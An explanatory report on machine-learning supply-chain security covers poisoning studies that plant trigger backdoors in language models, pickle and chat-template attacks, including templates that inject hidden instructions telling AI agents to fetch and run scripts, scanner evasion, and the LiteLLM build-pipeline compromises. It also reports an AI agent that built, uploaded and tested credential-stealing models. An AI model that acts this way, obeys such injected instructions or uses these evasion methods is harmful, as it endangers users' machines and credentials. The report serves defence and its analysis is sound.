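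According to a later study, they estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in this way. An attacker who came near that limit would presumably attract attention.

The proposed defences take little effort. Wikipedia could take snapshots of its articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back for a while and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. The second method delays the snapshot slightly, which hardly matters to someone who will spend weeks training a model on it.

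### How few documents it takes

Until recently, researchers described the strength of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data. This implied that large models have some protection, because even a small percentage of their training data is a lot of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

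They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. In the main runs, each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, so the largest was trained on over twenty times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, each containing some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They intended the model to learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

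With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked on every size of model, and about equally well. For the largest model, the sum is as follows:

- Poisoned text: 250 documents × 1,680 tokens on average = 420,000 tokens.
- All training text: 13 billion weights × 20 tokens = 260 billion tokens.
- Share: 420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

That is about one token in 620,000. An earlier study assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

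Further experiments suggest that the result isn't limited to gibberish. On another family of models, the number of poisoned examples also determined whether a trigger made the model switch from English to German. In fine-tuning, the researchers trained a model to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. The fine-tuning result is relevant to companies like Mercor, since developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could plant people among these contractors, though nobody has studied closely how practical that would be.

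The study has clear limits. Producing gibberish is a nuisance, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it during training. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted this early would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor gradually weakened. They also leave open whether more complicated behaviour, such as a harmful action by a model that operates other software, would take more documents. The largest model they trained, with 13 billion weights, is small compared with the largest in use.

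The study undermines the idea that a large training set dilutes poisoned data. An intruder who can write to only a small part of the set may have all the access they need, and a data team that watches only for large changes to its files could easily miss 250 new ones.

### Stored weights: theft and replacement

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the product of the whole training run without paying for it. The files are small compared with the data used to train the model. At the common format of two bytes per weight, a model with 13 billion weights takes up 26 gigabytes. If the complaint against Mercor is right about the 4 terabytes, the intruders there moved more than 150 times as much in a week. Even a trillion weights would take up only 2 terabytes. An organisation that hopes to detect theft from the volume of outgoing traffic should first compare the size of its model with that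 of an ordinary day's backups.

An intruder needs write access to replace stored weights. They can overwrite the finished model file after the final test, or swap a checkpoint so that training resumes from a doctored copy. The checkpoint swap may be harder to catch, because the hospital's engineers would test the resulting model themselves, and a model with a backdoor can pass an accuracy test.

An owner's main concern, theft or replacement of the weights, depends on whether the weights are secret. Microsoft offers the models in its GitHub project for free, so the danger there was replacement. A company that sells answers from a private model loses its main asset if someone copies the file, but it also has reason to fear replacement.

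### Choosing controls

Least privilege would have helped most in the Microsoft case. A read-only link to a single container would not have exposed any of the private data or let anyone alter the models, and creating it would have required only a few different choices. Least privilege is less effective against an intruder who steals credentials from people who need broad access. Short-lived credentials help in that case because a stolen one soon stops working. Since the breach, Mercor has begun to replace all its keys regularly, tightened its cloud permissions and arranged round-the-clock monitoring.

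Storage that keeps old versions of files is the best protection against changes and deletions. In versioned storage, overwriting a file adds a new version and leaves the previous one in place. Write-once storage blocks any change to a file for a set period. If the hospital group discovered that someone had relabelled two thousand pneumonia cases, it could restore last month's labels in an afternoon. Old versions don't help if the intruder has permission to delete them, or if they expire before the data team discovers the change. Write-once storage can also be a problem for medical records, because the group may have to remove a patient's images on request. Neither kind of storage prevents an intruder from copying the data.

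Content hashes work much better inside an organisation than on the open web, because a finished training set has no legitimate reason to change. The data team can record the hashes when it approves the dataset and compare them just before training. The hashes have to be kept somewhere that the image store's access keys don't open, or an intruder could change an image and its hash together. Even then, the hashes can't reveal false diagnoses that a dishonest labeller entered before approval.

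Access logs are often the only evidence that someone has copied a file, although they do not prevent copying. According to Wiz, an Azure customer has to switch on detailed logging separately for each storage account, and pays more as traffic grows. By default, the service keeps only summary figures, for up to 93 days. Microsoft's link was public for 1,069 days, so an owner relying on the default settings could not have known who used such a link in its first two and a half years, or what they did with it.

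## Model and dataset files that run code when opened

The model that outsiders could have overwritten in Microsoft's storage account was in a format that can also carry code. Other formats are designed not to carry code.

In a running program, a model is a set of objects in memory, including arrays of weights, a list of layers and settings. To save the model, the program converts these objects into a sequence of bytes (serialisation), and loading the file reverses the conversion. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) divide file formats into data-based formats, which describe the model, and code-based formats, which contain instructions for rebuilding it. The computer carries out those instructions when it loads a file in a code-based format.

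### How a pickle file rebuilds its contents

The most widely used code-based format is pickle, which comes with Python. According to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025), PyTorch made pickle its official format for saving models in 2018, and most of the industry followed. Pickle is convenient because it can save almost any Python object, even complicated ones, without extra work from the programmer.

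A pickle file can run code when opened because it is a small program. Python's built-in interpreter reads the file one instruction at a time and keeps intermediate results in a pile called a stack. Most instructions do routine work, such as adding a number to the stack. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky instructions into three groups: those that import a function or other object from elsewhere in Python, those that call it, and those that alter an existing object.

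A pickle file that stores the date 14 May 2026 could contain these instructions:

1. Import the function that creates dates, and put it on the stack.
2. Put the numbers 2026, 5 and 14 on the stack.
3. Bundle the three numbers together.
4. Call the function with the bundle, and replace both with the result.
5. Stop, and return whatever is on top of the stack.

Loading this file produces a date. If someone edits the first instruction to import the function that displays text on the screen, and replaces the numbers with the words "good morning", the file is still valid. The interpreter follows the same steps and displays the greeting while loading the file, although the user only asked to open it. The interpreter can call Python's functions for deleting files and opening network connections in the same way.

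In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that used pickle in this way. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025), loading one of them opened a connection that let an outsider control the computer. The models had apparently been online for more than eight months, though ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new method than a real campaign.

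Safer formats exist, but many publishers still use pickle. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories (folders that hold a model and its accompanying files) created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based models in 929 of them, or 9.3%. These repositories held 9,544 pickle-based model files, some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month. A year earlier, Liu and colleagues wrote that pickle still dominated model storage. Both findings can be true, because Qin and colleagues looked only at new and popular repositories, where publishers are more likely to have switched to safer formats.

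### Code beside the weights

Hugging Face's transformers library includes the code for many common types of model. For a new type, a publisher can put Python files in the repository and name them in a configuration file. To load such a model, a user must turn on an option called "trust remote code". The library then runs the publisher's files before it reads any weights, so they run regardless of the format of the weights.

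A dataset can also come with its own loading code. Intruders used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, as Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports. Publishers can instead tell users to run a script. Someone posing as OpenAI spread malware this way in May 2026, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

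Keras, a framework closely tied to TensorFlow, describes a model's structure in JSON, a plain-text data format. But it also supports Lambda layers, which can contain any Python expression. Keras saves that expression in the model file as compiled Python code. A setting called safe mode, on by default, blocks such code from loading. If a user turns it off, the code can run as soon as the model loads.

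Configuration files can be dangerous without containing any code. To rebuild a model, some libraries read the name of a class (a template for creating objects) and the values to pass to it from the model's metadata, then create the object. This is safe only if the library first checks that the class belongs in a model. Otherwise, whoever writes the metadata can choose something harmful from the software already on the user's computer. The machine-learning libraries NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok have all had this kind of flaw.

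Language models can also be attacked through their chat templates. A chat template is a short program, written in a language called Jinja, that often comes with the model. A chatbot's program uses it to combine the user's messages, the earlier replies and any standing instructions into one text that the model can process. A hostile template can attack the computer directly if the program that runs it doesn't restrict it enough. It can also add hidden instructions to the conversation, which have the same effect as hostile text in a web page or an email, although they get in by conventional means.

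Pillar Security (2025) showed that an attacker can hide instructions in the template of a GGUF file, a format that people use to run language models on their own computers. The instructions can stay inactive until a user asks about a particular subject. An attacker can also make the repository's web page show a clean template while the downloaded file contains the malicious one. Pillar reported this to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running such models. Pillar says their replies indicated that they did not consider this a vulnerability in their platforms and that users were responsible for vetting models.

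### An AI agent's malicious models

One attack on 24 November 2026 combined several of these methods. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a report on it by the security firm JFrog. A new account on Hugging Face published what looked like a fine-tuned version of Llama, a well-known open model. The model's configuration pointed to hostile Python files, two pickle files contained the same hostile code, and the chat template contained code designed to escape the restricted environment where templates normally run. The hostile code searched the victim's computer for keys and other credentials, then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A company monitoring its network would have seen only a connection to a site its machines already use.

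Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had produced it and published that machine's secrets, including an OpenAI key, a database password and a list of tasks. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the model. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent. Five hours after the upload, the same account published a second model, this time without weights, and Hugging Face did not flag it. By the end of the day Hugging Face had disabled all 13 of the account's repositories. JFrog found no sign of any victim other than the agent.

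Ordinary settings would have stopped most of this. PyTorch 2.6 and later reject both pickle files by default, and the transformers library runs chat templates in a restricted environment, although some servers don't. The Python files could run only if a user had turned on "trust remote code". ThreatRoundup advises users to read those files before turning that setting on, and to request one fixed version of a repository so that later changes don't reach them. It also advises companies to let their model servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it, which would have kept the stolen keys from leaving by this route.

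### Formats that contain only data

Hugging Face created the safetensors format as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file contains named arrays of numbers and their sizes. The format has no instructions for importing or calling functions, so a program that reads the file correctly does not run any code from it.

Besides the weights, a working model needs a program that defines its layers and the order in which they operate. Safetensors removes most of the danger of opening a stranger's file if that program is already part of a well-known library. But a user who runs the program from the stranger's repository could still be running hostile code.

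Digregorio and colleagues describe this as a difference between formats that store a complete model and formats that leave part of it out. Complete formats are more convenient, but custom models need custom code. Two formats avoid the need for custom code by limiting which models they can store. ONNX allows only operations from a fixed list, so publishers cannot convert every model to it. XGBoost, a framework for decision-tree models, can store a model as plain data because all its models share a basic structure.

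Other frameworks try to make complete models safe to load. Digregorio and colleagues examined these frameworks by hand and found six previously unknown flaws that each allowed code execution, including the first officially registered vulnerabilities in Keras's safe mode. They conclude that no file format can guarantee safe loading. They also surveyed machine-learning practitioners and found that names such as "safe mode" made people more confident in a setting than its record justified.

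An attacker can also use a file that contains only data to exploit a mistake in the program that reads it. huntr's *GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* describes errors of this kind in a GGUF reader. The reader failed to check a number in the file and could then overwrite other parts of memory, which might let an attacker run code. Developers can fix such errors with an update, but they can't do the same for pickle, because the format is designed to call functions.

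Chat templates remain a problem even for models in safetensors format. These models rely on separate configuration files for their templates, and an attacker can tamper with those files instead, according to a Spectrum Security warning cited in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* by the Hong Kong reporter 黃.

### Changing the wrapper and leaving the weights alone

A wrapper, the program that prepares a model's input and formats its output, can change the model's answers before the user sees them, even if the user has checked every weight. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, show how a malicious developer could publish an unmodified model with an altered wrapper.

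Arif and colleagues' wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the accompanying settings file contains two codes. When the model produces an answer, the wrapper calculates one code from the marker and a secret key, and another from its own text, ignoring comments and spacing. If both match the codes in the settings file, the wrapper alters the answer, for example by adding a banner. Otherwise, the user sees the original answer. Arif and colleagues also built simpler versions that needed only the settings file or only the wrapper, and found those easy to detect. When the trigger is split between the two files, someone who checks each file separately may find nothing wrong. They tested the method on fifteen deployments of language models, some of which also process images.

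In the hospital, a doctored wrapper could change a pneumonia probability from 0.92 to 0.09 before the radiologist sees it. The model file's hash would still match, and the model would still pass its accuracy test if the engineers ran it without the wrapper.

The elaborate trigger is probably less of a threat than it first seems. Neither published file contains the secret key, so somebody has to supply it on the machine where the wrapper runs, and an attacker with that much access usually has easier options. But the basic weakness doesn't depend on the trigger. Many organisations check or sign their weights but treat the wrapper and settings as text that anyone on the team may edit. Arif and colleagues propose a program that verifies the wrapper and records its behaviour. A small team could start by adding the wrapper and settings to the list of files whose hashes it already checks.

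### What scanners miss

A scanner examines a model file before anyone loads it. Hugging Face runs several on uploaded files, including one called PickleScan. Scanners have the advantage of not interfering with loading, but this also means that users can ignore their warnings. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, May 2026) describes a model on Hugging Face that, when loaded, searched the computer's files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had already marked the model as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

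Most pickle scanners compare the functions that a file imports with a list. A denylist contains functions known to be dangerous, and an allowlist contains functions known to be safe. Qin and colleagues tried three scanners on 685 harmless models from their survey for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result:

| Scanner | Type of list | Models it could scan | False alarms among those |
|---|---|---|---|
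| ModelScan | Denylist | 69.5% | 0% |
| PickleScan | Both | 98.4% | 22.8% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 99.6% | 99.4% |

If a scanner flags almost every harmless file, its users have no reason to act on its alarms. ModelScan raised no false alarms, but it couldn't read almost a third of the files, and it missed every example of one new attack that Qin and colleagues devised. None of the three scanners could read a further set of malicious files, which were packaged in ways the scanners weren't designed to handle.

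Liu and colleagues looked for such weaknesses systematically and tested them against four scanners. They grouped the weaknesses by class:

- **Unexpected packaging.** A framework may open an archive, decompress it or convert an old format before it gets to the pickle instructions. A scanner that does any of this differently may never find them. The researchers found 22 such routes in five frameworks, and the scanners missed 19 completely.
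- **Errors in the scanner.** Some files make a scanner stop before it finishes. Of nine ways to cause this, seven worked on all four scanners. The two models from February 2025 used a similar trick. Their files contained damaged data after the hostile instructions, so Python ran those instructions before it got to the damage, while PickleScan reported an error and missed the dangerous functions.
- **Indirect calls.** The file imports a harmless-looking library function that calls a dangerous one internally. Liu and colleagues found 133 usable functions. Almost all of them got past the scanners, and even the best scanner missed 89%.

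Denylists stay incomplete because there are so many indirect calls to cover. Python itself has only a few functions that can run arbitrary code, and these are easy to list. But thousands of other functions in popular libraries may call one of them internally, and each new release can add more. Liu and colleagues automated their search with a program that traces data through code and a language model that interprets the results, so others can presumably do the same. Even after a scanner's developers add all 133 functions to their list, an attacker who finds one more can use it to evade the scanner.

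Allowlists don't have this problem, but they are hard to keep up to date because every framework needs different functions and keeps adding new ones. PickleScan uses both kinds of list and leaves functions that are on neither for the user to judge, which Liu and colleagues say users often lack the expertise to do. In Qin and colleagues' survey, Hugging Face labelled about a third of the pickle files with valid results "caution" (2,998 of 8,859). It labelled another 21 "unsafe", all of which Qin and colleagues counted as harmless.

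Scanners improve after researchers publish an attack. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tested one of Liu and colleagues' examples about a year later, and six of eight security tools detected it. They then devised three new attacks and tested them on ten scanners and four model hubs. The most effective attack got past the scanners 63% of the time. It uses the name of an approved library but changes the code that the name refers to, and the scanners didn't check for that change.

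Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, checks how a file uses each imported function as well as the function's name. To do this, it works through the pickle instructions as Python would, tracking the stack without carrying out anything risky. The same function might restore part of an image detector in one file and do harm in another, and the difference shows in the values that the file passes to it. On a test set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, DITTO found every malicious model in three runs and raised false alarms for 0.7% of the harmless ones, or about seven. If that rate held for all 9,544 pickle files in the survey, someone would have to check about 67 by hand instead of roughly 3,000.

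These are the best results so far, but Qin and colleagues assembled the test set themselves, and it contains attacks they already knew about. PickleScan also looked better before Liu and colleagues tried to defeat it, and outsiders have not yet had much time to try the same with DITTO.

### Loaders that refuse to run most functions

A restricted loader checks each instruction as it loads the file and stops at any function that isn't on its allowlist. Unusual packaging can hide pickle instructions from a scanner but not from a restricted loader, which reads exactly what the framework is about to use. PyTorch's version, the weights-only loader, accepts arrays and simple values such as numbers and text. Pradhan and colleagues note that it blocks the indirect calls that Liu and colleagues found, because the functions involved aren't on its allowlist.

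Restricted loaders sometimes refuse to load harmless models. Qin and colleagues report on PickleBall, a restricted loader that other researchers presented in 2025. In its developers' tests, it refused 51 of 252 harmless models, about one in five. The 252 included 51 models from YOLO, a popular family of models for finding objects in images, and PickleBall refused 36 of those 51 YOLO models. Some of these models use functions that could be dangerous in another file, so adding those functions to the allowlist would weaken the protection. A user who needs a refused model immediately will be tempted to turn the restriction off.

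Pradhan and colleagues say their attack with the altered library is the first to get past PyTorch's weights-only loader. If so, it exposes every allowlist's assumption that an approved name still refers to the original code. Other researchers should check the claim because the loader is now PyTorch's default. Meanwhile, the default is still much safer than unrestricted loading, and it would have stopped the AI agent's pickle files.

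The hospital's data scientist could therefore choose a pre-trained model in safetensors format that needs no code from its publisher. If the only suitable model is a pickle file that the restricted loader refuses, she could open it in a container without network access or credentials, save the weights as safetensors and delete the container. Hostile code might still run, but it would have no credentials to steal and no easy way to send anything out.

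### How common malicious models are

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports the largest recent count. A project called Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. All five contained GGUF files with doctored chat templates.

Two of the files came from one account, which had hidden a Windows program in each file after the weights. Programs that run GGUF models never read that part of the file, so the models still worked. The chat template made the model begin every reply with a command, and anyone who copied and ran the command would start the hidden program, which let an attacker control the computer remotely. The other three, from a second account, were aimed at AI agents that can run commands themselves. When a user's message contained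 a common phrase such as "What is", the template added a false system instruction to fetch and run a script. Pillar had described this kind of tampering sixteen months earlier.

The 2,428 downloads don't mean 2,428 infected computers. One person may download a file several times, and chatting with the first account's models did no harm unless the user ran the command. That account added the command to its templates only on the day of the scan, up to four days after uploading the models. People who downloaded the models before then and didn't update them had the hidden program but apparently nothing to start it.

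Other counts are much higher. Pradhan and colleagues cite two earlier research scans, MalHug and ModelTracer, and The Next Web (2026) reports figures from Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face.

| Scan | Models or repositories examined | Reported | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malspark | 3,273,389 | 5 malicious | 1 in 655,000 |
| MalHug | about 760,000 | 91 malicious | 1 in 8,400 |
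| ModelTracer | 12,793 | 14 malicious | 1 in 914 |
| Protect AI | more than 4 million | 51,700 with "unsafe or suspicious" issues | about 1 in 77 |

Much of the difference comes from what each scan counts. Protect AI's figure covers anything suspicious, most of which may be harmless. When JFrog found about 100 models with hidden behaviour in 2024, it considered only ten of them "truly malicious", according to an Ars Technica report reposted by l33tdawg (2024). The others seemed to be demonstrations by researchers or curious users.

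Malspark's rate is probably too low for a different reason. Its published scanning tool looks for hidden data and suspicious templates in GGUF files, and only 226,310 of the repositories contained that format. If the scan used the same method, a better estimate of the rate is five in 226,310, or about 1 in 45,000. Such a scan wouldn't find malicious pickle files, malicious Python scripts, or a backdoor in the weights.

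It also covered only one day and one hub. Hugging Face had removed the AI agent's 13 repositories two days earlier, so they weren't counted. One of the five models Malspark found was still available from Ollama, another site for downloading models, after Hugging Face had taken it down.

Another campaign ran on Hugging Face in several waves around the time of the scan, mostly on 29 and 30 November. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that JFrog found at least 3,501 fake application pages and 201 model repositories linked to it. The pages sent visitors through GitHub to another website, which told them to paste a command into Windows. Some of the model repositories were empty, so even a perfect scanner for model files would have found nothing in them.

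## Software packages and build pipelines

The hospital's data scientist can choose a model format that holds only data, but the libraries that load the model are other people's code, and she has to run them on her machine.

### Dependencies and pinned versions

Suppose she also wants to try out language models and installs an agent framework, a library for building programs that act on a language model's output. The framework is a direct dependency of her project because she chose to install it. It requires LiteLLM, a package that lets a program send requests to many language-model providers in one common format. LiteLLM is a transitive dependency, which she didn't choose and may not know she has.

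Every package lists the versions of other packages that it accepts. It may accept any version, a range such as "2.0 or later", or one exact version. When several versions fit, the installer normally takes the newest, so two people who run the same command a day apart can end up with different software. This gives users bug fixes without any effort on their part, but it can also install malicious releases in the same way.

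A team can stop the installer from choosing package versions by pinning, which means recording the exact version of each package to install. The record has to include transitive dependencies. If a data scientist pins only a framework that depends on LiteLLM, the installer will still pick the newest LiteLLM. A pin can identify a version by its label or by a cryptographic hash of its contents. Some sites let a publisher move a label to different contents, but a hash matches only the original.

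### Why a build pipeline holds release credentials

A build pipeline uploads new versions of a package unattended, so it needs its own copy of the publishing token. Many teams store the token as an environment variable, a named value that every program running in the same environment can read.

The pipeline also runs third-party tools, such as test frameworks and vulnerability scanners. If they share an environment with the upload step, each can read the publishing token, though only the upload step needs it. A malicious scanner could copy the token and still finish its scan as usual. The scanner's author could then use the token to publish a release from any computer. The registry would accept the release as genuine, and it would reach every user whose installer fetches the newest version.

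### March 2026: from Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an attractive target because its users give it their keys to many language-model services. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* puts the package's downloads at more than 95 million a month. The company behind it, BerriAI, publishes under the name LiteLLM.

The attack began at another company, Aqua Security. Aqua makes Trivy, a free program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. After an earlier intrusion, Aqua had replaced only some of its credentials, which left the intruders a way back in. Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) describes how, on 19 March, a group calling itself TeamPCP used one of Aqua's service accounts (accounts for automated programs) to publish a malicious release of Trivy, version 0.69.4.

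The group also tampered with the component that runs Trivy on GitHub's build service, moving 75 of its 76 version labels to point to malicious code. A team that had pinned the component to an old version by one of those labels would still have run the malicious code.

LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner in its build pipeline. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) lists three causes of the compromise that followed: all the pipeline's steps shared one environment; that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to the registries that hold LiteLLM's containers; and the pipeline did not pin Trivy, so it installed the poisoned version. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company, currently believe that the attackers obtained the credentials when the scanner read them during a routine security check, but they do not present this as proven.

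The attackers got in through a check meant to make LiteLLM safer. A researcher at the security firm Endor Labs, quoted by ITPro, thinks TeamPCP chose security tools deliberately, because such tools run in places likely to hold valuable credentials.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, TeamPCP used the stolen token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI without going through LiteLLM's pipeline. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. The public source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a user who read it before installing the package would have found nothing wrong.

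In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's server component. Version 1.82.8 also installed a startup file, which Python runs every time it starts, so the code ran even if nobody used LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), it looked for the following:

- environment variables
- keys for logging in to other machines
- credentials for the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft
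- access tokens for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on a cluster
- database passwords

The code encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. According to ITPro, it also tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters by starting a high-privilege container on every machine, and it could install a program that regularly checked for further instructions. Mercor, the data supplier described earlier, was one of the companies the attackers reached through these releases.

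The startup file exposed the attack. McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, found that his computer had run out of memory shortly after he installed version 1.82.8. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the malicious code started a second copy of Python, which ran the startup file and started a third, and so on. McMahon recounts in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) how he traced the problem to LiteLLM and got PyPI to quarantine the package, which stops people from installing it. If TeamPCP had stopped at version 1.82.7, its code might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

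The attackers also tried to slow the response. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) reports that the attackers flooded the public discussion of the attack on GitHub with automated messages, then used compromised maintainer accounts to close the discussion as "not planned".

### Why the official Docker image was safe

Many companies run LiteLLM from its official Docker image, a ready-made container, and were not affected. LiteLLM builds the image from a list of exact package versions and doesn't use the copy of LiteLLM on PyPI, so neither malicious version could get into it. People who built their own image during the attack and installed LiteLLM from PyPI without specifying a version were at risk.

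Pinning only partly explains why the Docker images were unaffected. According to Dholakia and Jaff, the credentials for publishing Docker images were in the same environment as the PyPI token, so TeamPCP could probably have published a malicious image too. LiteLLM later checked its recent images and found them clean, so TeamPCP apparently either didn't try to publish one or didn't have time.

### How long the attack lasted and how many it reached

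The figures for the March attack differ widely, mainly because they measure different things. LiteLLM provided the figures for how long the attack lasted. In August, two security companies, Hudson Rock and CloudSEK, estimated its scale. Their estimates appear in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) and SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026).

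| Figure | Origin | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 40 minutes | LiteLLM | Time from the first malicious upload until PyPI quarantined the package |
| 5 hours 21 minutes | LiteLLM's advice to users | The period, 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, in which anyone who installed LiteLLM should check their machines |
| 2,488 | Hudson Rock | Corporate domains linked to a stolen archive of 153 gigabytes |
| Close to 2,500 | CloudSEK | Organisations whose data may have been exposed |
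| More than 430,000 | CloudSEK | Build pipelines that may have been exposed |

The longer period is a safety margin. It ends at 16:00 because LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages by then. Nobody should have been able to install them from PyPI after the quarantine.

The 40-minute figure is harder to confirm. Integrity360 says FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48, 69 minutes after the first upload. McMahon could not have asked for a quarantine before he knew of the problem, so one of the two times must be wrong. LiteLLM dealt with PyPI directly and is probably the better source, though it has a reason to prefer the shorter figure. Integrity360 may have recorded the time of McMahon's public warning instead of his discovery.

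The two estimates of about 2,500 may not be independent, because both companies may have worked from the same stolen data. The number of domains can also differ from the number of organisations. One company can own several domains, and a company's domain might be in the archive because a contractor's machine held a password to one of its systems. SC Media lists Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Salesforce as potentially affected, and reports CloudSEK's warning that its figures are a reconstruction of possible exposure and need independent checking.

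CloudSEK's two figures imply an average of about 172 pipelines per organisation. That seems high, and the larger figure, which is not a count of victims, may include separate runs or files from the same pipeline.

### October 2026: the genuine pipeline publishes malware

LiteLLM stopped all releases for a week and rebuilt its pipeline. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists the changes. Tests and security scans now ran in isolated environments, and the release process moved to a separate code repository. For PyPI, LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing, in which the registry checks that an upload comes from an approved build process and then issues a short-lived token, so there was no permanent publishing token to steal. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the company also allowed only one account to publish and tied it to a particular laptop in its office.

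On 21 October this pipeline published a malicious version, 1.107.0. LiteLLM released its analysis of the cause two days later. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, and The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) both summarise it. Together with IT-Administrator's account of the release itself, they give this sequence:

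1. On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal platform on which the company ran AI agents. The team noticed, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.
2. On 10 October, an intruder used that key to enter the platform and took the GitHub token with which the agents proposed code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all of the owner's rights over every repository.
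3. The intruder used the owner's rights to start automated jobs that collected secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. Early in the week of the attack, LiteLLM relaxed the rule about the office laptop so that engineers could deliver fixes to customers every day. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release.
5. On 21 October, the intruder switched off the protection on the release instructions and changed them to fetch code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm. The genuine one is BerriAI/litellm. One stolen token started the release and another approved it. The intruder then used a third account to delete the records of the run.

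Press reports from the first two days give a different origin for the tokens. Help Net Security, for example, reported that LiteLLM initially believed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had sometimes included a user's GitHub token in its responses, and that the intruder had found the tokens in LiteLLM's logs. LiteLLM (2026) has since warned that some of its first statements were inaccurate or incomplete, and treats the analysis of 23 October as the definitive account.

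The malicious package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. This time the official Docker image was affected too, from 11:46 to 14:20, because the intruder controlled the pipeline that built it. Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise registry were not affected. As in March, the code ran and collected credentials whenever Python started. It also looked for login files for AI coding assistants and for the provider keys that LiteLLM stores in its database.

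Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the intruder was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could be used to run. A company that read about the attack the next morning and replaced its keys immediately would have been too late to prevent this testing.

### Which control failed

LiteLLM concludes that a company must replace any key that may have been exposed. This is correct but incomplete. Cancelling the master key in May would have stopped the attack at its first step, and fully replacing the credentials at Aqua might have prevented the March attack.

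Companies will sometimes overlook a key, but this one should not have led to a release. The agents only needed permission to propose changes to some repositories, but LiteLLM had given them a token with complete control over every repository, including the release repository it had separated after March. If the agents had used a service account with narrow rights, the intruder would still have had access to an internal tool but would have needed another way into the pipeline.

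The approval rule was weak for a related reason. It required two people to agree to a release, which works only if one intruder can't impersonate both. The intruder obtained every token by starting from the same key, so the controls were hardly independent, although LiteLLM first said that the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls". The office laptop rule was a better safeguard because a copied token was not enough to satisfy it. The intruder had owner's rights for eleven days but published the malicious version only in the week when LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule. The timing suggests that the rule had been an obstacle, though it may be a coincidence, and an owner might have been able to remove the rule anyway.

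### Earlier routes into a build

In December 2024, someone published versions of Ultralytics, the package behind the YOLO image models, that installed a cryptocurrency miner. TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware* reports that the package's developer withdrew versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 and released a clean version, but users soon found the same problem in versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46.

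TechRadar says that the intruder had broken into an account. PyPI's analysis, published that month, instead traces the first two compromised Ultralytics versions to the build process. An outsider's proposed code change triggered an automated job, which the intruder used to alter stored files that the genuine release process later reused. For the second pair, the intruder used a publishing token that Ultralytics no longer needed but had not revoked.

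PyTorch and TensorFlow both had a weakness in their self-hosted build machines, which a project runs itself instead of renting a fresh machine for each job. If the project doesn't wipe the machine between jobs, a program left behind by one job can monitor the next. Open-source projects also test code that strangers propose, so a stranger may be able to leave such a program.

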